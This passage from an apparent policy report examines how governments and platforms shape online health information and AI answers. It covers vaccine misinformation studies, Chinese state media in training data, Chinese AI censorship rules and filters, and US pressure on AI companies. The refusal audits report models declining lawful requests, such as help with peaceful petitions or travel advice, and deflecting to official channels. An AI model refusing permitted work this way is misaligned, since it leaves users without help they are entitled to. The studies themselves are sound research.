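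Unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccines lowered willingness to get vaccinated by 2.28 points per user, 46 times as much as the flagged links did. Each view had a smaller effect, but there were far more views. One Chicago Tribune story, headlined "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine", got 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined.

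Flagged links may have had so few views partly because Facebook was already demoting them, so the comparison doesn't prove that fact-checking was useless. But demotion can't account for most of the gap. Even if flagged links would have had five times as many views without it, their effect would have been about 0.25 points, a ninth of the effect of the unflagged stories. A more serious limitation is that the data cover only links, not photos, videos or plain text, so they would not include the asbestos meme that annoyed Andy Slavitt.

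The researchers estimated that about 3 million more Americans would have got vaccinated if nobody on Facebook had seen the sceptical stories. This total is much less certain than the comparison, because it assumes that survey answers given just after reading a headline predict what people do weeks later, and that the effects of many headlines add up. *Effects of antivaccine tweets on COVID-19 vaccinations, cases, and deaths* (2026) used actual vaccination rates rather than survey answers. Its model compared US counties with more and less exposure to anti-vaccine tweets, and attributed about 14,000 vaccine refusals to the tweets between February and August 2021, with at least 8 additional deaths.

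These two totals differ by a factor of about 200. Some difference is expected, because one covers mainstream news on Facebook and the other covers only anti-vaccine posts on a smaller platform. County comparisons may also mislead, because places where people see more anti-vaccine tweets may differ in other ways. But if the 14,000 figure is even roughly right, removing every anti-vaccine tweet that spring and summer would barely have changed the vaccination rate.

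### What follows for true but discouraging stories

Allen, Watts and Rand's result gives officials a reason to press platforms to demote true stories. During the same months, the White House was asking Facebook about posts that broke no rule, and those were the right posts to ask about if the goal was to get as many people vaccinated as possible. The researchers suggested that platforms consider acting on content that is misleading but not literally false.

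The same result is also an argument against trying to reduce the effect. A rule against falsehoods would leave most of it in place, and a rule broad enough to reduce it would have to suppress a lot of accurate news. The doctor in the Tribune story really had died, and the article acknowledged that the cause was uncertain. The best predictor of a headline's effect was whether it suggested harm, so a platform trying to reduce that effect would also demote early reports of real side effects. In April 2021, those could have included the news that Israel was investigating heart inflammation in young men.

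The calculation also counts every drop in willingness as an equal loss, whether the person who put off vaccination was 80 or a healthy teenager.

Similar arithmetic applies to AI assistants, since even a slight change in how an assistant describes a side effect reaches everyone who asks about it. But an assistant can also explain how often healthy people die in any two-week period, vaccinated or not, which Facebook's ranking system could not do.

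### YouTube's mistakes in spring 2020

When YouTube sent its reviewers home in March 2020, it chose to remove too much rather than too little. It removed 11.4 million videos in the second quarter, and its software was the first to detect 95% of them, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* reports that appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000 and restored videos from 41,000 to 161,000.

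Those 161,000 videos were half of the appeals but only 1.4% of the removals, and the true error rate could be almost anywhere between those two figures. Half is likely to be too high, because people probably appeal more often when they have a good case. The 1.4% may be too low, because fewer than 3% of removals led to an appeal, and many people with a good case may not have bothered. Uploaders also had less reason to object because YouTube had stopped giving penalty points, called strikes, for most removals that no human had reviewed. The number of restored videos quadrupled, which is more informative because it shows that YouTube made many more mistakes that people noticed.

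These totals cover removals under all of YouTube's rules. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reports that removals for violent extremism alone rose from about 260,000 to 921,000. YouTube first published a separate count for misinformation in the second quarter of 2022, when it accounted for about 122,000 of 4.4 million removals, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines implementation update for Q2 2022*. COVID-19 videos were probably a small share in 2020 as well, since YouTube removed roughly 200,000 of them between February and October of that year, compared with 11.4 million videos of all kinds in a single quarter.

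### Community Notes

Adding information to a post avoids some of these problems, because the post stays up. On X (formerly Twitter), volunteers can write a short correction called a Community Note. X displays the note under the post once enough contributors with different perspectives have rated it helpful, as Sensible Medicine's *X's Community Notes Are a Model for Public Health Success* explains.

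A team led by researchers at the University of California San Diego checked how accurate these notes were. Of 45,783 notes from the programme's first year, 657 were about COVID-19 vaccination, according to PatientEngagementHIT's *Community Notes effectively targets medical misinformation on X*. The team's reviewers, who included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, assessed a random sample of 205. They rated 97% entirely accurate and 0.5% inaccurate, according to ASCP's *Community Notes On X Debunk COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation, Study Finds* (2024). About 7% relied on sources with low credibility.

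Notes can also deal with stories that are true but misleading. A note under the Tribune headline could have said that nobody yet knew why the doctor had died. But 657 notes in a year is not many. The study also did not measure how many misleading posts had no note, or whether the notes changed anyone's mind.

The notes also date from December 2022 onwards, after scientists had answered most of the big questions about the vaccines. In March 2020, a careful volunteer might well have cited the WHO in a note saying that the virus was not airborne. That note would have been wrong, but readers could still have seen the post it was meant to correct.

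### Government requests and the platforms' own choices

No public dataset separates the effect of government requests from the platforms' own decisions. Twitter published monthly totals of the tweets and accounts it removed under its COVID-19 rules, but the totals don't show who had complained about those tweets and accounts. Timing doesn't separate the two effects well either, because Facebook and Twitter both announced their bans on false vaccine claims in December 2020, before Biden took office. A study that starts then measures the effect of the companies' own rules together with any effect of later White House pressure.

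To separate the two, researchers would need a dated list of the posts that officials complained about and the platform's records of how it treated those posts and similar ones that no official had mentioned. If the platform removed the first set sooner or more often, the difference would be a fair estimate of what the complaints achieved. The published emails contain parts of such a list, but only the platforms have the rest. The comparison would still miss the effect of general pressure to "do more", because a new rule adopted in response would affect both sets of posts.

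## Model audits and training experiments: how state control reaches AI answers

It is also hard to separate a government's influence from a company's own choices in AI models, but researchers can test these models in ways that nobody outside Facebook could test its moderation system in 2021. They can ask a model the same question a hundred times, change one word and ask again, or train a copy on different text and see how its answers change.

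Their tests point to two routes by which a state can shape answers. It can fill the web with its own text, which developers everywhere then collect as training data. It can also order developers under its control to restrict what their models produce. The most detailed evidence on both routes comes from China.

### State-written text in training data

Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State media control influences large language models* (2026), traced the first route in six studies. The broadest study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its official language. The researchers asked two OpenAI models and two Anthropic models nearly 5,000 questions about these countries and their leaders and institutions, once in English and once in the local language. They then translated each pair of answers into one language and had a model pick the one more favourable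 to the country. GPT-4o judged the OpenAI answers and Claude Opus judged the Anthropic ones, so two of the four models judged their own answers. The Anthropic results barely changed when GPT-4o judged those too.

The less press freedom a country had, the more often the local-language answer was the more favorable one. In the countries with the freest press, the two answers were about equally favorable, or the local one was more critical. The pattern disappeared when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages, which rules out the explanation that some languages simply have a more positive tone. But countries with little press freedom also differ from others in wealth, size and much else, so the researchers looked more closely at how the influence could work in one country, China.

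They began with two collections of text that the Chinese state had written or selected. One held about 530,000 newspaper articles based on government scripts, and the other about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches President Xi Jinping's political thought. They compared both with the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset that contains nearly 190 million Chinese web documents. Two documents counted as a match if they had enough five-word sequences in common. In simplified form:

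$$\text{similarity} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n_1 n_2}}$$

Here $s$ is the number of sequences the two documents share, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of sequences in each. The researchers set the threshold at 0.2, so two documents with 400 sequences each would need to share 80. When two assistants read pairs just above the threshold, one thought 86% involved copying and the other thought 95% did.

About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, matched the state's text. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Waight and colleagues point out that 1.64% is about 41 times the share that comes from Chinese Wikipedia, but this comparison uses copied text for the state and web addresses for Wikipedia. When they searched for text copied from Wikipedia in the same way, the ratio of state text to Wikipedia text was 12 to 1.

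Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest came from other websites that repeated the state's wording, so a developer could not remove that wording by excluding official sources.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested indirectly whether the companies' models had seen this text. They took 1,000 phrases of 20 words typical of the state's writing and gave each model the first ten words of each phrase. Five models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The models had almost certainly seen the phrases in training, though perhaps on one of the many sites that had copied them.

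### What the text does to a model

The text could be in the data without changing any answers, so Waight and colleagues tested its effect. They started with Llama 2, a Meta model trained on very little Chinese, and trained three copies further, each on a different kind of Chinese text. One copy got the scripted articles, another got unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers on similar topics, and the third got ordinary web pages. They then trained all three the same way to answer questions.

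After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the first copy of the model gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but less so. After each copy had trained on 64,000 documents, the researchers asked it in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. The copy trained on web pages said it was, while the copy trained on scripted articles called China a democratic country. The effect was strongest in simplified Chinese, the script of the articles, and spread most to Japanese and traditional Chinese, which share many of its characters.

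Because the three copies differed only in their training text, the experiment provides evidence of causation, which the comparison of 37 countries could not. But it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a commercial model. Models tend to retain best what they were trained on last, and in this experiment the state's text came last, after almost no other Chinese text. A large commercial model is trained on the same material mixed with far more text from other sources.

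The researchers therefore looked for the same effect in commercial products. They asked GPT-3.5 questions about China in Chinese and in English, translated the answers to hide which language each question had been asked in, and had nine research assistants choose the more favourable answer. They chose the answer to the Chinese question 75% of the time, compared with 53%, close to chance, for questions on other subjects. When a model judged the answers instead, the figure for questions about China was 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. Both models showed a stronger effect than the smaller model from the same company.

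The result also held for questions that real people had typed. The researchers took 822 questions that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 more from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Every model they tested again answered more favourably in Chinese.

This gap may have causes other than state control. People writing in Chinese may favour China for the same reasons that people anywhere favour their own country. The Llama experiment suggests that this matters, since ordinary Chinese web pages also moved the model somewhat in China's favour, although people wrote those pages under censorship too. The gap also doesn't show which language's answer is more accurate, and the English one could be too harsh.

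Most of these tests used models from 2023 and 2024, which are now old. Waight and colleagues say they replicated the phrase test, the comparison of Chinese with English and the study of 37 countries on the newest models available when the paper came out. Their companion website lets readers explore the results. They note that a company could hide the gap between languages, for instance by translating every question into English before answering. Users would then get the same answer in every language, but the state's text would still be in the training data.

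The slant was much greater in DeepSeek-R1, whose developer answers to the Chinese government. Its answers were more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of the questions, in both English and Chinese. DeepSeek and OpenAI could have collected much the same text from the web, so training data alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

### China's rules for AI companies

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the requirements. Article 4 requires companies to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, endangers national security or harms the nation's image. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before the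 public can use it. Companies must also ensure that their training data is lawful, screen out illegal content and retrain models that produce it.

The rules therefore cover several of the points where a state can influence an answer, from the training data to the final filter. As with YY and WeChat in 2020, the government leaves the details to the companies and punishes those that do too little. The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, counted 238 services that completed the registration in 2024. Its teams check how models answer politically sensitive questions, according to the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank that Pan and Xu quote.

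China's regulator publishes some of the results. In 2025 it ran a campaign against the "abuse" of AI, and reported that the company BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies' models had become more accurate at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic material. The government's general demand is public, but the list of topics each company decides to block remains hidden. In the United States, it took subpoenas to learn what the White House had asked of Facebook.

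### 145 questions for nine models

Pan and Xu tested whether models from China behave differently. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, on subjects that the government had censored on social media, that Human Rights Watch had reported on, or whose Wikipedia pages the government had blocked. They put the questions to four models from China and five from the United States, holding 100 separate conversations with nearly every model. Most of the models dated from 2023, but DeepSeek and GPT-4o represented early 2025.

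When Pan and Xu asked in Chinese, BaiChuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even when the researchers left out the refusals.

Accuracy differed less consistently between the Chinese and American models. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM were in the same range as the American models, at about 8%. Some of the errors looked deliberate. When asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, and said that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law". Other errors may have been ordinary mistakes. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner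 of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. Censorship is unlikely to explain that answer, and weak models often invent biographies of people they have little information about.

Pan and Xu considered other explanations for the refusals. If Chinese training data were the cause, a model should refuse much more in Chinese than in English. All the models refused somewhat more in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. If the Chinese companies had weaker technology or different customers, their models should also do badly on harmless questions. But on 30 less sensitive subjects, such as Xi Jinping and the law against domestic violence, the Chinese models refused far less and the gap with the American models was much smaller.

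The second test is good evidence against weak technology as the explanation, but weaker evidence against gaps in the training data. The researchers confirmed that the 30 subjects were less sensitive by checking that Baidu, a censored search engine, had information about them. A Chinese model would also have had plenty of training text on those subjects, so past censorship could produce a similar pattern without anyone training the model to refuse.

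The timing also suggests that the 2023 rules may have increased refusals. ChatGLM, which refused least of the Chinese models, was the only one tested in a version released before the rules took effect. But it came out of a university, so its developers may have had different priorities. Pan and Xu say their study does not prove that the rules caused the refusals, because they compared existing models at particular moments and could not vary the law.

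Pan and Xu also mention a refusal that probably no regulator wanted. DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about Mutianyu, a popular section of the Great Wall near Beijing. They guess that a slogan praising Mao Zedong on a nearby hillside triggered the refusal. A tourist can easily find the information elsewhere, but someone who gets a similar refusal to a medical question might not know that politics was involved.

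### Changing only the country

A more precise test keeps the request the same and changes only where it takes place. Liu and colleagues did this with ten newer models, using requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. They wrote three versions of each request, naming Chinese cities in one, cities in a foreign democracy in another, and invented places in the third. The table gives the share of English-language requests that the models refused.

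| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave a user a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers substituted Chinese cities, it refused and recommended official channels. A model that was only cautious about politics in general would have treated all three versions of the request alike.

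Refusals also depended on what the user wanted to do. The Chinese models refused 60% of requests that involved organising other people and 33% of those that only expressed an opinion. They even refused 54% of requests to organise people in support of the government. This matches research on Chinese social media, where criticism often survives censorship but calls for people to act together do not. The models were stricter, though, refusing 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anybody. Three of the four could correctly label such requests as harmless opinion about 95% of the time, so misunderstanding does not explain their refusals. Liu and colleagues think the companies may be cautious because a regulator is more likely to punish them for a model that says too much than for one that says too little.

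The difference in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about a foreign country was about 62 percentage points in English but only about 20 in Chinese. One reason is that in 23% of their Chinese answers, compared with 2% in English, the models avoided the request without refusing it, for example by sending the user to an official channel. Counting these evasions as refusals widened the gap in Chinese, but it remained smaller than in English. A test that counts only refusals would make the models look more helpful than they are, especially to the people who use them most.

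The American models refused nearly a quarter of the requests about China and practically none of the others, even though no Chinese regulator can order OpenAI or Google to refuse these requests. The models may have learned that political organising is dangerous in China and refused for the user's safety, or they may have absorbed a Chinese view of it from their training data. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but it shows that a model can treat China as a special case without any order from the Chinese government. Chinese regulation therefore probably explains only part of the 62-point gap.

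Whatever the reason, someone in Beijing who wants help with a lawful petition gets less of it from an American model than someone in Atlanta does.

### Where a chat service blocks an answer

None of these tests show whether a refusal comes from the model or from software around it. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues could often distinguish the two by examining the data that five Chinese chat services sent to the user's browser. In March 2025 they asked each service 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, five times each, and compared what the browser received with what it displayed.

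The services blocked questions at three stages. Some rejected a question as soon as the user sent it. Others searched the web, found relevant pages and then stopped before writing anything. All five sometimes withdrew all or part of an answer after starting or even finishing it. The table shows how many questions each service blocked at least once, out of 240 across the three languages.

| Service | Company | Questions blocked | Most common stage |
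|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | Baidu | 186 | The answer |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI | 117 | The answer |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 88 | The answer |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 62 | The question |
| Doubao | ByteDance | 14 | The question |

The withdrawn answers are the best evidence in any of these studies that companies censor on purpose. When asked "Who is the leader of China?", Qwen generated an ordinary, correct reply that named Xi Jinping, but the user saw only a warning that the output might contain "inappropriate content". Neither a gap in the training data nor weak technology can explain this, because the model had already produced the answer. The company had installed a filter that discarded it, and Chinese law gives companies an obvious reason to install one.

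The example also shows that the filters can be crude, since Xi's name alone seems to have triggered this one in a reply that officials had no reason to object to. Blocks on answers were also inconsistent. Services blocked their answer to a question in 349 cases, but in only 29 of those did they block it on all five attempts, because the model worded its reply differently each time. Blocks on questions were much more consistent, and four of the services always rejected a question in Chinese about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989.

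All five companies work under the same rules, yet Baidu blocked 13 times as many questions as ByteDance. This is what one would expect if the government leaves companies to guess where the limits are. But Ablove and colleagues counted only blocks by the surrounding software, and a service that rarely blocks questions may censor more through the model itself. They came across some refusals by models and at least one subtler answer. When they asked Qwen in Chinese why Qin Gang had lost his job as foreign minister, four of five replies mentioned reports of an extramarital affair. The fifth said he had not been dismissed and called his departure a "normal cadre rotation".

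A user who received only the fifth reply would have had no reason to suspect anything. But it was only one of five, which suggests that the company had not trained the model to follow the official account reliably. In early 2025, at least, filters were a more dependable censorship tool than training, and they are also easier for outsiders to detect.

The web searches also favored the companies' own sites. Baidu's service took 45% of its links from Baidu sites, and ByteDance's took 22% from the company's news platform. Yet the services also retrieved pages from Wikipedia and the New York Times, which people in mainland China can't normally open. The researchers ran their main tests from the United States and repeated them in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, with similar results. They ran none of these tests from mainland China, where the services may behave differently.

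### What the tests cover about COVID-19

These studies contain very little direct evidence about the pandemic. Only one question on Pan and Xu's list is clearly connected to it, a request for information about Zhang Zhan, a citizen journalist who went to prison for her reports from Wuhan. Pan and Xu published refusal rates by broad topic, not for each question. They put the question about Zhang under freedom of expression, where Chinese models refused less than they did on democracy movements or ethnic minorities. The 60% and 36% averages therefore can't be read as the refusal rate for that question, but the underlying answers are public, so anyone could calculate it.

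None of the 145 questions is about where the virus came from. Waight and colleagues mostly asked about leaders, institutions and political systems, and Liu and colleagues about political activity. Their findings still allow some predictions. China's government has promoted more than one explanation for the outbreak, including imported frozen goods and an American origin. If state media repeated either explanation in standard wording, like the political phrases that Waight and colleagues found in training data, a model might present it as more plausible in Chinese than in English. Chinese models might also refuse to help bereaved families in Wuhan organise a petition, because that request has both features that made them refuse in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

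Filters that react to leaders' names, as WeChat's often did in early 2020, could also block good answers. A good answer about how the authorities handled the first weeks of the outbreak would probably mention Xi, and a service like Qwen's might withdraw it for that reason alone. These are untested guesses, but they would be easy to test.

### Vaccine schedules in 56 languages

Waight and colleagues also ran a smaller test, which comes closer to health advice than anything else in these studies but in which no government was censoring or promoting itself. Most countries publish a schedule of the ages at which children should get each vaccine, and the schedules differ. The researchers collected 1,128 recommendations from 59 countries, each for one dose of one vaccine. They asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, in each country's main language, how many months old a child should be for that dose.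 The question didn't name a country.

Whatever the language, the models most often gave the age in the American schedule. GPT-4 did so 78% of the time, GPT-4o 69% and Claude Opus 65%. Some of these answers were also right locally, because many countries recommend the same age as the United States. But where a country's advice differed, the models still gave the American age between 51% and 69% of the time.

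The country's own advice appeared more often when few people elsewhere spoke its language. Where the local recommendation differed from the American one, GPT-4o gave the local age an estimated 8% of the time if 60% of the language's speakers lived in the country, and 17% if 98% did. A question in a widely spoken language could come from several countries, so failing to give the local age is more understandable in the first case. But a parent who asks in a language that almost nobody speaks abroad presumably wants to know what the local clinic will do, and GPT-4o still gave a different age about five times out of six.

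This probably happened because the American schedule appeared most often in the models' training data, and the United States didn't have to pressure anyone. The age in the American schedule isn't necessarily worse for the child, but it may not match the appointment the clinic offers, and a parent who notices the difference may wonder which to trust. One country's health authority can also influence advice to parents in dozens of others, and any mistakes it makes can spread the same way.

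## Orders, letters and contracts: pressure on AI companies outside China

China's regulator makes Chinese services undergo a political review before release, but no American regulator can require this of OpenAI for ChatGPT. Officials outside China have instead threatened investigations, set conditions on what their governments buy, and argued that a slanted answer is a form of false advertising. The table covers five episodes, none of which was about a health question. India is the only place where a company said afterward that it had dealt with the answer.

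| Episode | Lever | Answers at issue | Change in a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, February and March 2024 | Regulation, with the power to block a service behind it | Gemini on whether the prime minister is a fascist | Google said it had addressed the problem |
| Biden administration's AI policies, as House Republicans described them in December 2024 | Voluntary commitments, regulation and research grants | No particular answer | None shown |
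| Missouri, July 2025 | Threat of a consumer-protection investigation | Rankings of presidents on antisemitism | None shown |
| US purchasing rules, from July 2025 | Government contracts | Historical images and "ideological" answers | None shown since the order |
| Federal Trade Commission, July 2026 | Consumer-protection law | Any answer that serves an aim users don't know about | None shown |

### India and one answer from Gemini

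In February 2024 a user asked Gemini, Google's AI assistant, whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, is a fascist. Gemini replied that critics had accused him of pursuing policies that some experts consider fascist. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior technology minister, wrote on X that answers like this violated India's rules for online intermediaries and parts of its criminal code. Google soon said it had worked quickly to address the issue, and that Gemini could be unreliable on politics and current events.

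In an advisory on 1 March, the technology ministry told platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering unreliable or under-tested AI models to Indian users, and to make sure their models did not threaten the integrity of elections. A general election was a few weeks away. Startups objected loudly, and it was doubtful that a mere advisory could create a licensing system. On 15 March the ministry issued a replacement advisory in which it dropped the permission requirement but still asked for warning labels.

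Google's statement is the strongest evidence in any of the five episodes that an answer changed, but it is weak evidence that Chandrasekhar caused the change. Google was already repairing Gemini that week because of an outcry in the United States over its images. It also stopped Gemini from answering many questions about elections, in India and elsewhere, but it had announced that plan in December 2023, before he complained. Still, Chandrasekhar had singled out one answer, much as Andy Slavitt singled out the asbestos meme, and his government could block a service and imprison company staff. A company facing those powers can easily protect itself by having the model decline the whole subject.

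### The House report on AI

In December 2024, Jim Jordan's committee staff, who had published the Facebook and Amazon emails that May, accused the Biden administration of trying to control AI to suppress speech. Their report, *Censorship's Next Frontier*, dealt largely with general policy: commitments that the White House had obtained from leading developers in 2023, Biden's executive order on AI that October, and federal grants for tools that detect misinformation. The staff argued that officials who asked developers to reduce "bias" and "harmful" output were asking them to build in the administration's politics.

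The Biden administration described the same policies as safety measures. The companies had made the commitments voluntarily, and the parts of the executive order on discrimination dealt largely with decisions such as who gets housing or public benefits, where civil rights law already applied. Both descriptions could be partly right. A company that trains a model to avoid bias in hiring may well change the model's other answers about race, and an official who asks for less bias doesn't control how far the company goes.

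Evidence like Amazon's March 2021 email, in which an employee gave the administration's criticism as the reason for a decision, would settle the matter. Jordan was still looking for such evidence in March 2025. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* reports that he demanded records from 16 technology companies to find out whether Biden officials had pressed them to censor lawful speech in their AI products. Nobody has yet tied a change in a particular model to such a request.

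### Missouri's letters about President Trump

On 9 July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about how chatbots ranked the last five presidents on antisemitism. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, had asked six chatbots for the ranking. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI put Trump last. Grok and DeepSeek put him first, and Microsoft's Copilot refused to answer.

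Microsoft got a letter anyway. In it, Bailey (2025) counted Copilot among the three chatbots that had rated Trump "dead last" and demanded all documents on why it had ranked him unfavorably, which it had not done. The Missouri Attorney General's press release announcing the letters, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, names the correct three, though it also lists Copilot among the chatbots that gave "deeply misleading answers". Bailey had misread the test he was relying on to accuse companies of distorting facts.

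Bailey argued that the companies present their chatbots as neutral finders of fact, that the ranking was factually wrong, and that they might therefore be deceiving consumers under the Missouri Merchandising Practices Act. As proof of the error, he cited Trump's move of the US embassy to Jerusalem, the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states, and Trump's Jewish relatives. These facts are relevant to a judgment about Trump, but a ranking of presidents on antisemitism is an opinion, and facts cannot prove it false as they can a wrong date. In his letter to Microsoft, Bailey also quotes no advertisement in which the company promised neutrality.

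He added that if its answers were biased, Microsoft might lose the "safe harbor" that federal law gives to neutral publishers. He presumably meant Section 230, which doesn't require neutrality. It covers only what other people post, so it may not protect text that a company's own model writes, even if that text is neutral.

By the factors that courts use, these letters look more like threats than Slavitt's emails to Facebook do. Unlike Slavitt, Bailey could enforce the law he cited, and he told Microsoft that its activities fell "squarely within my authority". He asked for "voluntary compliance" and never asked for a different ranking, but neither point rules out a threat under *Bantam Books*.

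Two First Amendment scholars told Platformer that the companies had a strong legal position. Genevieve Lakier said that Bailey's power to enforce consumer law did not entitle him to threaten an investigation in order to change how a product ranks the president. Evelyn Douek of Stanford called the fraud theory "so performatively ridiculous that calling a lawyer is almost a mistake". She added that winning in court is often not the goal of such letters. Bailey had asked for every document about restricting or down-ranking any input, which could cover most of what a company has written about training its model. An embarrassing email among those documents would be useful to him even if he never sued.

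Missouri had itself sued the Biden administration over similar pressure. Kazaryan and Haek, of the research group The Future of Free Speech, compare the letters with the state's 2023 complaint, in which Bailey accused federal officials of using "threats of adverse government action" to make platforms censor speech. In his press release, Bailey presented the letters as a continuation of the lawsuit, on the theory that a chatbot that criticizes Trump is itself censoring. He could fairly say that Biden officials targeted ordinary people's posts, while he was questioning companies about their own products. That distinction would matter if he had found a false advertisement, but he had not, so he was objecting to the chatbots' answers about a politician he supported.

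He sent no letter to xAI, whose chatbot, Grok, had ranked Trump first. Platformer noted that Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler" that week, which might have been relevant to the attorney general's concern about antisemitism.

Bailey has since left office, and Missouri did not sue. FIRE's *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech* argues that the threat "no doubt" put considerable pressure on OpenAI to revise its answers. That may be right, but nobody has shown that any of the four companies revised its answers in response. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft gave Platformer no comment. Even if ChatGPT ranked Trump higher in a later test, that wouldn't show that the threat was the cause, because models change every few months for many reasons and can answer the same question differently each time.

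### What the US government requires of the AI it buys

Two weeks after the letters, on 23 July 2025, Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

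Trump gave three examples of what he wanted to prevent. One model had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in its images. Another had refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements, and a third had asserted that nobody should "misgender" a person even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The order names no company, but the first description fits Gemini. Google had stopped Gemini from generating images of people in February 2024, 17 months before the order, after the images were widely ridiculed.

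The principle on uncertainty is good, and officials would have given better advice about masks in 2020 if they had followed it. The neutrality principle is harder to apply because the order itself is not neutral. It counts the use of concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as part of DEI. In 2020 Black Americans died of COVID-19 at higher rates than white Americans. A full explanation would have to consider unequal treatment and access to care, and an agency could call that explanation either truthful or ideological.

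Companies can satisfy Trump's neutrality principle fairly easily by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or test results, so a model with a slant could still qualify if the slant is visible. If an agency ends a contract because the company broke its terms and didn't fix the problem, the company pays for removing the system.

In December 2025, the budget director turned the order into instructions for agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). He dropped the words "such as DEI" from the neutrality principle, which makes it read more evenly. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and they must give their staff a way to report answers that break the principles. Every seller of an LLM has to provide a usage policy, a summary of how the model was built and tested, user guides and a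 channel for complaints. For riskier uses, agencies can also ask for the system prompt's instructions on handling contradictory information and the kinds of output the model's filters block. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget director extends it.

Agencies can also ask whether a company changed its model to comply with any government "other than the U.S. Federal Government". A truthful reply could reveal pressure from the Chinese or Indian government, or a change made to satisfy Colorado. The guidance doesn't include a similar question about changes that U.S. federal officials requested.

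The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) shows how a government can apply this pressure through contracts. Since May 2026 the department has required its contracting officers to include a clause on the principles when they buy AI, except in the contracts under which outside organizations run most of its laboratories. If the government reports "repeated or systemic" inaccurate answers or identifies systematic bias, the contractor must correct the problem at its own expense, by changing the configuration or by further training. The contractor must also test for bias on question sets that the government defines, and give notice before changing safety policies in ways likely to affect accuracy or neutrality. If it doesn't fix a problem in time, the department can withhold payment.

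If a department employee asks an assistant where the COVID-19 virus came from, the order's language on uncertainty favors answering that nobody knows for certain. But the White House's website calls a laboratory leak the "true" origin, and under the clause the government decides which answers are inaccurate. The department's intelligence analysts lean toward a laboratory accident only with low confidence, so a conscientious official could easily defend the careful answer, but the contract does not require anyone to consult the analysts. Its main safeguards are that the government must act "reasonably" and that the clause on inaccuracy requires a pattern of inaccurate answers, not just one.

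The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many agencies, has been drafting its own clause. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, its March 2026 draft overrode a company's standard terms wherever the two conflicted, and again named DEI as an example of dogma. The draft would also have let the government use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes a milder version from June. It drops that license, protects trade secrets, caps what a company pays for removing a system, and requires written notice and a chance to fix problems before the government ends a contract for cause. According to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026), the clause was still a proposal in July. The changes suggest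 that AI companies can bargain over written terms, which is harder to do when an official complains by phone.

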